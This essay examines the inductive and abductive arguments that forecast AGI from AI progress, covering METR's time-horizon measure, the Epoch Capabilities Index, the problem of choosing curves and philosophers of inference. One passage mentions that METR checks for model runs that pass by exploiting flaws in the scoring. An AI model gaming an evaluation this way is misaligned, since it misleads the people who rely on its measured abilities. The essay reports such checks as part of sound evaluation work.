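# Arguments from current AI progress to artificial general intelligence

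## What the arguments claim and how they are built

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive work. Several AI companies have said they intend to build it, according to an overview of the term by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. People disagree widely about when it will arrive. There are no past cases from which to estimate a date, so most people who predict one argue from what AI systems do now and how fast they are improving.

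Some arguments extrapolate a trend. A forecaster picks a measure of AI performance, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete (their "time horizon"), and plots it against each model's release date. The measure rises steadily, so the forecaster extends the line to the level of a human professional and reads off the year. Other arguments start from a single achievement, such as an AI system proving a theorem that had defeated mathematicians for decades. An observer decides that the best explanation is a general ability to reason, and concludes that AGI must be close. Sceptics often reason in the same way from failures. When a system fails a puzzle that a child could solve, the best explanation seems to be that it lacks some ingredient of intelligence, so they conclude that AGI must be far off.

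The forecaster relies on induction, while the observer and the sceptic rely on abduction. These two kinds of inference go wrong in different ways, and evidence that weakens one may not affect the other.

### Induction and abduction

Induction is inference from observed cases, or from a past pattern, to cases that nobody has observed yet. In its simplest form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* calls enumerative induction, we observe a number of Fs that are all G and conclude that all Fs are G. A more modest version concludes only that the next F will be G. Extending a curve is similar to the modest version but uses numbers. It concludes that the next models will fall on the line because past models did.

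Abduction is reasoning from evidence to whatever would best explain it. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word, used beans to show how it differs from induction. A person who takes handfuls from a bag, finds that every bean is white and concludes that the whole bag is white is using induction. If the person instead finds a handful of white beans near a bag that holds only white beans, and guesses that the handful came from the bag, the inference is what Peirce at first called a hypothesis. In his later schema, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, a person observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be "a matter of course" if some hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect, but not to conclude, that the hypothesis is true. Peirce saw abduction mainly as the way people come up with ideas that they must then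 test.

The modern sense is stronger. In 1965 Gilbert Harman described "the inference to the best explanation", in which the reasoner concludes that a hypothesis is true because it explains the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. Harman adds, in the passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, that the reasoner must first be able to reject all the alternatives. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues point out in *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, that Harman mentioned simplicity, plausibility, scope and freedom from ad hoc assumptions as criteria for a better explanation but did not elaborate on them.

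Lipton (2000) argues in *Inference to the Best Explanation* that a reasoner should infer the best of the competing explanations, and only when it is good enough. Lipton also separates the likeliest explanation from the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. For example, it is very likely correct that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power", but this explains almost nothing. On this view, scientists use loveliness as a guide to likeliness, favouring explanations that cover more, are more precise or supply a mechanism.

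That guide can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) cites work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people sometimes grossly overrated simple explanations relative to complicated ones. It also cites studies in which people who could think of an explanation for a possible event tended to overestimate how likely the event was. "General intelligence" is a very simple and sweeping explanation of an AI system's success, so some suspicion of its appeal seems healthy.

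In a valid deduction, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. Inductive and abductive arguments lack this guarantee because their conclusions go beyond their premises, and one more premise can undermine them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim and Harry have ended their friendship after a terrible row, and then somebody sees them jogging together. The best explanation is that they have made up. But if they are also former business partners with money still to sort out, that could explain the jog instead. The original premises are all still true, but they no longer support the conclusion.

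A reason to expect change undermines an induction, even without contrary data. Peirce discussed fitting an algebraic formula to the volume of water at different temperatures. Such a formula can predict very well within the range of temperatures measured and still fail completely at the boiling point, and the quality of the fit doesn't reveal this. Someone who knows about boiling can distrust the formula there without seeing a bad data point. Peirce thought that an induction weakens the further it extends beyond the observations, and that a very long extension deserves little credit unless it also explains some fact that people can check.

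A critic can attack an abduction in a different way, by offering a better explanation or by showing that the list of candidates was poor from the start.

### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen raised the worry about poor lists in his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*. Anyone who infers the best explanation can choose only among hypotheses that somebody has proposed, and the one they choose may be "the best of a bad lot". Comparing the hypotheses shows at most that one is better than the others. To believe that one, a person must already think that the list is more likely than not to contain the truth, and the comparison can't establish that.

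An explanation is less likely to be right if the list of candidates may be incomplete. Suppose an observer has four explanations for an AI result and gives the favourite an 80% chance, assuming that one of the four is right. If the observer thinks there is only a 50% chance that the list contains the right explanation, the favourite's chance drops to 40%.

Van Fraassen considers and rejects some ways out. One is that evolution has given people a knack for finding the right hypotheses, but natural selection rewarded past success, and a new theory has to succeed in the future. Another is that people have to choose something. A forced choice reveals little about belief, since a walker who will probably die of exposure overnight may sensibly leap a crevasse without expecting to reach the other side. (Similarly, a government can plan for early AGI without believing that it is coming early.) Adding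 "none of the above" to the list ensures that the truth is on it, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new entry generally makes no definite predictions, so nobody can judge how well it explains anything.

Later philosophers have either repaired the rule or disputed the objection. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, calls these responses "revisionary" and "reactionary" respectively. Lipton's repair requires the best explanation to be good enough, though nobody has supplied a criterion for "good enough". Theo Kuipers proposed concluding only that the best candidate is closer to the truth than its rivals. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would let people infer an explanation only once they have justified beliefs about the whole set of easily available ones, so the inference would come rather late in an inquiry.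 Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, instead disputes the objection, arguing that if it were serious it would threaten every form of inference, and that it criticizes abduction for failing to do something abduction was never meant to do.

Davey's condition looks like the better working rule for arguments about AI, because researchers have only begun to explain how large models work. Schupbach may still be right about inference in general.

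The problem of the missing candidate survives translation into probabilities. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, is:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The odds on a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. The probability of the evidence if H is false, P(E | not-H), has to account for every way H could be false, including ways nobody has thought of. A person who overlooks a rival hypothesis that would have made the evidence unsurprising will underestimate this probability and be too confident in H.

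Explanatory merit can help people estimate these probabilities when data are thin. Adding a bonus for it on top of Bayes' rule is riskier, as an example from van Fraassen shows. A die has an unknown bias. If the first four tosses all come up ace, Bayes' rule gives a chance of about 0.87 for a fifth ace, but a character named Peter, who gives extra credit to hypotheses that explain the run, says 0.9. Before the tosses, a friend sells Peter three bets for a total of $1,371.72, at prices Peter considers fair. If the four aces come up, the friend buys one bet back at Peter's new price. Whether or not they do, Peter collects $1,300, for a net loss of $71.72. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of such rules answer that such a rule might still reach the truth faster on average, which could be worth the loss.

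### The two arguments in steps

The forecaster's inductive argument, written out in full, has six steps:

1. A measure of AI performance has so far followed a certain curve.
2. It will keep to that curve until a given date (the continuation premise).
3. The measure stands for general ability, or moves together with it (the bridge premise).
4. A certain level on the measure amounts to AGI (the threshold premise).
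5. The curve reaches that level by the given date.
6. So AGI will exist by that date.

In this form the conclusion follows from the premises, so the uncertainty is about whether the premises are true. Steps 1 and 5 are measurement and arithmetic. Most of the uncertainty is in the three named premises, which need different kinds of evidence. For example, news about chip supply is relevant to the continuation premise but not to whether a test measures general ability. If a forecaster gives each of the three an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is about 51%.

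That 51% is not the probability of AGI by the date, because AGI could arrive by then even if the argument fails. For instance, the trend could break because progress speeds up rather than slows down, which would bring the date forward.

The continuation premise can be supported in two different ways. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, might infer that all elephants are grey from the count alone, or because that would best explain the count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the second inference as abduction. Similarly, a forecaster can extend a curve simply because it has held, or because a known cause, such as growth in computing power, explains why it has held. Knowing the cause is more useful because it gives the forecaster an idea of when to stop extending the curve.

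The inductive argument's bridge premise, which links test scores to general ability, relies on abduction rather than induction. Lipton observes that an astronomer can use a principle of "More of the Same" to infer from one star's red-shifted light that another star's light will be red-shifted, but not to infer that the star is moving away from the earth, which nobody observes directly. Similarly, a run of test scores supports a prediction about further test scores, but inferring general ability from them requires the claim that general ability explains the scores.

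The observer's abductive argument needs seven steps:

1. AI systems succeed at certain tasks and fail at certain others.
2. Several hypotheses could explain this record, among them a general ability to reason, skill confined to the kinds of task in the training data, recall of similar solutions, and large-scale search with a reliable way of checking answers.
3. General ability explains the record better than the other candidates do.
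4. It is also a good explanation in its own right, and the list probably contains the truth.
5. So the systems are general to some degree.
6. What they still lack is small enough, and developers are supplying it fast enough, for AGI to come soon.
7. So AGI is near.

Step 3 requires more than showing that general ability would have produced the proof, because a large search might have produced it too. Lipton's model of a good comparison is the work of Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century physician who studied childbed fever in a hospital where almost all the cases fell in one of two maternity wards. Semmelweis rejected any explanation that applied equally to both wards, since it could not account for the difference. He found that medical students went straight from autopsies to examine women in the ward with the fever. Once the students disinfected their hands, women there stopped contracting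 it. The equivalent for AI is a task on which a system would succeed through general ability but fail through search or recall.

Steps 1 to 5 could all be sound without implying a date for AGI, because a system can be general to some degree and still fall far short of it. Step 6 needs a rate of progress, and the obvious source is a measured trend, which brings back the continuation premise. The sceptic's version has the same gap. Even if a missing ingredient is the best explanation of a system's failures, that doesn't tell us whether researchers will need six months or forty years to find it.

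### What counts as AGI

Both arguments end in a claim about AGI, a term people use for rather different things. METR cites an early definition, from 1997 writing on international security, that required systems to rival the human brain in complexity and speed and to be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews the several targets that current forecasts use, four of which matter most here.

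| Target | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | In the charter of OpenAI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Machines can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person; in a stricter wording, they outperform people at every task |
| Full automation of labour | Machines can take over every human occupation |
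| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills |

The definitions differ in how well a system must perform and on which tasks. TED-AI uses the best experts as its standard, while the looser HLMI wording uses a typical worker. But TED-AI covers only cognitive work, while full automation of labour includes jobs such as plumbing and nursing. The phrase "most economically valuable work" does not specify which tasks count or how many of them make up "most". Dan Hendrycks and colleagues score systems on ten human cognitive abilities rather than on occupations.

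Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers reported by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2047, while the median date for full automation of labour was 2116. They describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but they also list the 69-year gap among the effects of question framing. Framing probably accounts for much of the gap, since a machine that outperformed people at every task could presumably do every job, and it is hard to see what else would take another 69 years.

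Forecasters also need to specify which event they are dating. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: the first time any system has a capability, most likely inside the company that built it; the deployment of that capability in widely used products and workflows; and the start of measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

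Trends in test results and inferences from a striking proof are evidence about whether a capability exists. Predicting when it will affect society also requires a premise about adoption, and the precedents vary widely. Productivity gains from electrifying American factories lagged the first adoption by two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Neither is a close match for AGI, because software spreads faster than factory wiring, and opening a chatbot account requires far less change than reorganising a firm around one.

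## Extrapolating a measured trend

Many forecasters who extrapolate a trend use METR's time horizon, partly because people outside the field can understand its unit, hours of skilled human work. Forecasters can use it to estimate when AI will complete tasks that take a skilled person a day or a month. The reliability of these estimates depends on how the human working times were obtained.

### How METR measures a time horizon

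METR begins with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as answering a question about the syntax of a programming language, take a person a few seconds. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a harder one, which is to speed up a program that tests share-trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics processors. This takes a human programmer about eight hours. Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

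METR then pays skilled professionals ("baseliners") to do the tasks and times them, generally giving them the same instructions and tools as the AI models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful baseliners' times. The ordinary mean would give more weight to a very slow person and make the times about 25% longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

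Each AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also check for runs in which the model got its pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. They then fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, and h and β are numbers chosen to fit that model's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for any other success rate p gives:

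p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks and a slope of roughly 0.6, so its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. On the same curve, its chance of success on a 24-hour task would be about 40%.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do, so the figure doesn't mean that a model works alone for 12 hours. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

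The trend comes from a separate, second step. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes it as an ordinary regression of the logarithm of the horizon on the model's release date:

log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

METR fits this line to the models that were the best available when they were released. If dates are in months, the doubling time is 1/b months. The first step does not use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the exponential growth seen in the horizons is not built into the method.

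### From seven months to under four

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the task set, increasing the total from 170 tasks to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR then compared doubling times on the old and new sets.

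| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Released from 2019 on | 196 days | 196 days |
| Released from 2023 on | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released from 2024 on | 109 days | 89 days |

In the table, trends that start later are faster. Progress since 2023 also looks about a fifth faster on the revised tasks than on the old ones, although most of the models are the same. The 2019 row provides little evidence about the effect of changing the tasks, because METR kept its old estimates for the three oldest models. On the new tasks, estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The measured doubling time therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models.

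Even the revised set soon became too easy. By May 2026 METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported METR's results on new, harder tasks, with horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which lies between the January figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024. So the November result supports the faster rate METR had already seen, but it isn't evidence of a further speed-up.

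To extrapolate, a forecaster needs only the current horizon h, the doubling time T and a target length L:

time to reach L = T × log₂(L / h)

METR's usual target is a month of full-time work, or 167 hours. Going from 27 hours to 167 is a factor of 6.2, or 2.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, the trend would reach the target in nine to ten months, around September 2027. At the old rate of seven months per doubling, it would take about 18 months, until mid-2028. When METR first did this calculation, in 2025, it got 2030.

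The 27-hour figure covers tasks whose answers can be checked, mostly in software. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update also included more open-ended work, and that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Horizons can also be much shorter on a company's own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

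The meaning of a horizon of a month or more is also unclear. METR (2026) observes that most human projects of that length involve other people, whereas all the test tasks are self-contained. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. The tasks include no such interaction, so we can't tell which from the results.

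### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. It calculates such intervals by drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The results vary widely for a strong model because few tasks are long enough for it to fail. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20 hours.

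The shallow slope makes this worse. With β at 0.6, a drop in the success rate from 50% to 40% corresponds to a doubling of task length, so a few lucky or unlucky results on long tasks can move the horizon by hours.

Results on easy tasks also affect the measured horizon, and better results can lower it. When METR (2026) replaced every failure by Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, so a few careless mistakes there flatten the whole curve and move its midpoint, the 50% horizon, towards longer tasks. Without those mistakes the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles.

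The human times also have errors. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to how METR collected them for HCAST, the source of most of the tasks longer than a minute. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional network and paid them by the hour, so they earned more if they took longer. The original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task.

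METR offered bonuses for finishing quickly, which must have offset some of that incentive. The objection about small samples is harder to dismiss. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. In the January task set, METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. Lee calculates that a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate, and METR would have to find a programmer who was free to spend a month on it.

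Witkin also suspects that models have seen solutions to many of the tasks in training. METR can test part of this by leaving out the tasks it has published. Most models' 50% horizons then move by 5–10%, some up and some down. The exception is Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls by 40% to about seven hours. Nearly all of the drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's own simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR's explanation is that the model is good at this kind of task and that a few tasks strongly affect the estimate.

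These errors distort the trend much less than they distort any single horizon. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor. On a logarithmic scale, the whole line moves up without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through METR's whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two baseliners would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, because someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. METR says it excludes those attempts because people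 often failed for irrelevant reasons.

A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which moves the forecast date by a little over four months at the November rate, however distant the target is. An error in the doubling time moves the date further when more doublings remain. Going from 27 hours to a full work year of about 2,000 hours takes 6.2 doublings, or 22 months at the new rate and 43 at the old one. The choice of rate therefore changes this forecast by about 21 months, far more than the quality of the baseliners does.

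An error in METR's task times distorts the measured doubling time if it grows or shrinks with task length. Suppose the times are right for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for 27-hour tasks. The true growth would then be from 1 hour to 13.5, which is one doubling fewer, and the true doubling time would be about 4.6 months instead of 3.6. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this possibility, since the times for most of the longer tasks rely on guesses. ErnestScribbler points to a possible bias in the other direction. If METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical professional, and true progress would be faster than measured. The available data can't rule that out. Timing people on more of the long tasks would improve the estimate of the trend more than refining the curve-fitting further.

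### Does human time measure difficulty?

A more basic objection is that the time a task takes a person may have little to do with how hard it is for a machine. *The latest AI scaling graph*, by Marcus and Ernest Davis, gives the example of counting words, where the time a person needs depends mostly on the length of the passage. Marcus and Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks but call GPT-4's four-minute horizon "completely arbitrary". They think GPT-4 could reach 50% success at 30 seconds of human time on one reasonable set of tasks and at 20 minutes on another.

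Nguyen and Fithian used results from 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task was for the models, and compared that with how long the task takes humans. Longer tasks were clearly harder overall. But between about 2 and 30 minutes the relationship nearly vanished, and a 25-minute task was barely harder than a 3-minute one. GPT-4's four-minute horizon is in that range, so Marcus and Davis chose a good example. Their objection is much weaker for tasks longer than half an hour, where human time predicts difficulty again and where the recent models' horizons lie.

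The flat stretch also means that equal steps on METR's chart don't represent equal gains in ability. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a tenfold increase, as is going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but Nguyen and Fithian found the first increase much easier. The choice of tasks may therefore account for some of the apparent speed of progress in the years when horizons were a few minutes long. Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, among tasks of a hundred hours or more.

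In other fields, the time a task takes people may not predict at all whether models succeed at it. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, human time was a poor predictor. A forecaster who measures tasks in hours of human work has to check, for each new kind of task, that the tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Another kind of trend does without human times. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score for each model. It relies on item-response theory, a set of statistical methods used in educational testing to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In a simple form:

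ln[p / (1 − p)] = β(C − D)

Here p is the model's expected score on a test, from 0 to 1, C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and β is how sharply scores respond to the gap between C and D. For the index, each test is a whole benchmark. A computer searches for the set of capabilities and difficulties that best reproduces all the known scores.

This allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose β is 1 and an old model scores 50% on test A. A newer model scores 88% on A, which puts it 2 units above the old model, and 50% on a harder test B. If the latest model takes only B and scores 88%, it is 2 units above the newer model and so 4 above the old one. A test is no longer useful for comparing models once most of them score near the maximum, but linking tests in this way allows a trend to continue as harder tests replace old ones.

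The time horizon is closely related to the index. Nguyen and Fithian describe METR's method as item-response theory with an outside scale, human time, attached to the difficulties. The index has no such scale, so it can include tests for which nobody has timed any humans, but its points have no meaning outside the index. A forecaster can extend the line to a score 20 points higher than today's, but can't tell from the definition what a model with that score could do. This makes the threshold premise, that a certain level amounts to AGI, even harder to support for the index than for the time horizon.

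Forecasters work around this by converting index points into hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, a model 15 points ahead of another can complete tasks eight times as long. The rule is based on the models METR has tested, so applying it to stronger ones adds a second extrapolation. Converting to hours also brings back the errors in human completion times that the index had avoided.

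A single score can also hide differences between fields. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. How fast an overall score rises will therefore depend partly on how many of its benchmarks test those fields.

Neither measure has units of equal size, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI does. One degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a doubling of the time horizon or a point on the index may represent a larger gain in capability at one level than at another. Lewis concludes that claims about whether AI is improving exponentially or slowing down lack a firm basis.

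The choice of scale matters more for forecasting than for describing past progress. Stretching one part of the scale changes the shape of the curve, so progress that forms a straight line on one scale bends on another, and extending a straight line on each gives different dates for the same achievement. It doesn't change which models came first or when a model passed a given test. METR's logarithmic scale has the advantage that its line has been fairly straight since 2019, though that alone doesn't mean it will stay straight.

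## Will the trend continue?

METR's line has been straight so far. This supports the continuation premise (that the trend will keep its form) less than one might expect, because curves that diverge widely in the future can fit the same past data almost equally well.

### Three curves through the same points

Write h for the time horizon and t for the date. The main candidates are:

- exponential: h = A × e^(rt)
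- logistic: h = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))
- hyperbolic: h = B / (s − t)

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. A logistic curve, or S-curve, is almost exponential at first. It reaches half of its ceiling K at its inflection point, date m, then gains fewer hours each month and levels off. A hyperbolic curve grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite at date s. No real quantity does that, so anyone who uses a hyperbolic curve must expect growth to depart from it before s.

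The growth rate, as a share of the current level, is r for the exponential, r × (1 − h/K) for the logistic and 1/(s − t) for the hyperbolic. So a logistic curve at 10% of its ceiling has lost only 10% of its original growth rate. If its doubling time starts at 3.6 months, it lengthens like this:

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate remaining | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 3.6 months |
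| 10% | 90% | 4.0 months |
| 50% | 50% | 7.2 months |
| 90% | 10% | 36 months |

A change in the doubling time from 3.6 to 4.0 months would be very hard to detect. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis from early 2026, estimates the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

Suppose the logistic curve has a ceiling of 270 hours and the best models have just reached 27. After 11 months, the logistic curve is at 135 hours and the exponential is at 243, a difference within the error of METR's estimates for strong models. After 23 months, the logistic curve is at 243 hours and the exponential is at nearly 2,200. On the logistic curve, models would reach METR's one-month mark of 167 hours only four or five months later than on the exponential, but they would never reach a work year of 2,000 hours.

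The same reanalysis fitted four shapes to METR's results: a straight line on the logarithmic scale, two curves that can bend upwards, and an S-curve. All four fitted about equally well. The straight line reached a month-long horizon in September 2028 on average, and the upward-bending curves reached it in late 2027 or January 2028. The S-curve almost never reached it. The reanalysis also tried a curve with a singularity, but the estimated date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

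Predicting new results is a harder test of a curve than fitting old ones. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to results up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and one for all other models. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. Most AGI forecasts also cover much longer periods than six months.

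### Goodman and Norton on induction

More data would rule out some curves, but more than one would always fit. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed why in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). In his example, an object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The observations therefore fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the second implies that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

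A grue-like hypothesis about AI is that horizons grow exponentially until the end of 2026 and then stop. It fits every result so far exactly as well as plain exponential growth does. Goodman answered the objection that such dates are arbitrary by pointing out that for someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", "green" needs a date in its definition. His own solution was to prefer terms that people have long used in successful predictions. That rules out grue, but it doesn't help much with METR's chart, since scientists have long used both exponential and logistic curves successfully.

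John Norton's "material theory of induction" (2003) is more useful here. Norton argues that inductions are justified by facts about their subject matter, not by a general rule. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, a chemist can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. An argument of the same form fails for wax. A few samples that melt at 91°C don't show that all wax does, because "wax" covers many different mixtures.

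By Norton's standard, the straightness of METR's line is weak evidence that the trend will continue unless someone can identify facts about AI development that would keep it straight. The obvious candidate is growth in computing power and research effort, but that growth has physical and financial limits. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months. METR said it was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

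### A plateau forecast and its outcome

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) forecast that the trend could soon flatten. It fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 models, each the best available when it came out. METR had reported that such a curve would have its inflection point far in the future, but this fit placed it in the past, on 6 June 2025.

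Ge and colleagues' logistic curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The logistic curve has an extra parameter, and they fitted it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimises errors in the horizon's logarithm. When errors are in units of time, a model with a horizon of a few seconds hardly affects the fit, so the result depends mostly on the handful of models released since late 2024.

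They also offered a model with a mechanism:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability is what a model can do without special training in reasoning, and "reasoning" is the gain from that training. Each follows its own S-curve, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning took over just as base ability was flattening, so together they looked like one exponential. The combined curve stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

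The simpler curve failed almost at once. A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. The best models had horizons of about one hour in March 2025 and a little over two in August, so a curve with its inflection in June must have a ceiling below about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same month as the paper, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its wide confidence interval was five hours. The 27-hour horizons that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November also count against the July plateau in the second model. METR's original exponential was also too low, since doubling every seven months from GPT-5's two hours would have given only about ten hours by November.

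Ge and colleagues had presented their curves as a plausible alternative, to show how fragile exponential forecasts were. Such forecasts are fragile, and the failure of one predicted ceiling doesn't rule out a higher one, but it does show how poorly a logistic fit can locate the ceiling. The later conference version, *Position*, nevertheless has the firmer subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", and its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past.

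Scott Alexander responded in May 2026 with the Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but denies that anyone can tell from this when it will happen. The essay lists forecasters who repeatedly predicted a levelling-off that didn't come. The United Nations kept projecting that falling birth rates would soon steady, and official forecasters kept predicting that solar installations would flatten the following year.

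These are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how often plateau forecasts fail. Alexander also gives an example of a real plateau. Airspeed records rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to ramjets, then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. This is close to the second model in the Wharton paper, in which each technology follows its own S-curve and progress depends on the next one arriving. The two sides mainly disagree about what to assume when nobody knows whether another breakthrough is coming.

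### Lindy's law

Alexander's default is Lindy's law, which holds that a process will typically continue for about as long as it has already lasted. The essay dates the current era of AI from 2019, so the trend was seven years old and should last about another seven. The law implies a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

The simplest derivation assumes that the observer has arrived at a random moment in the trend's life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For a trend of age a to end within s more years, that share must be greater than a/(a + s), which has probability:

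P(ends within s years) = s / (a + s)

With a = 7 and s = 2, this is 2/9, or 22%. Alexander illustrates the formula with a geyser. The chance of an eruption in the next hour is 86% if the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, and about one in 900 million if it last erupted 100,000 years ago.

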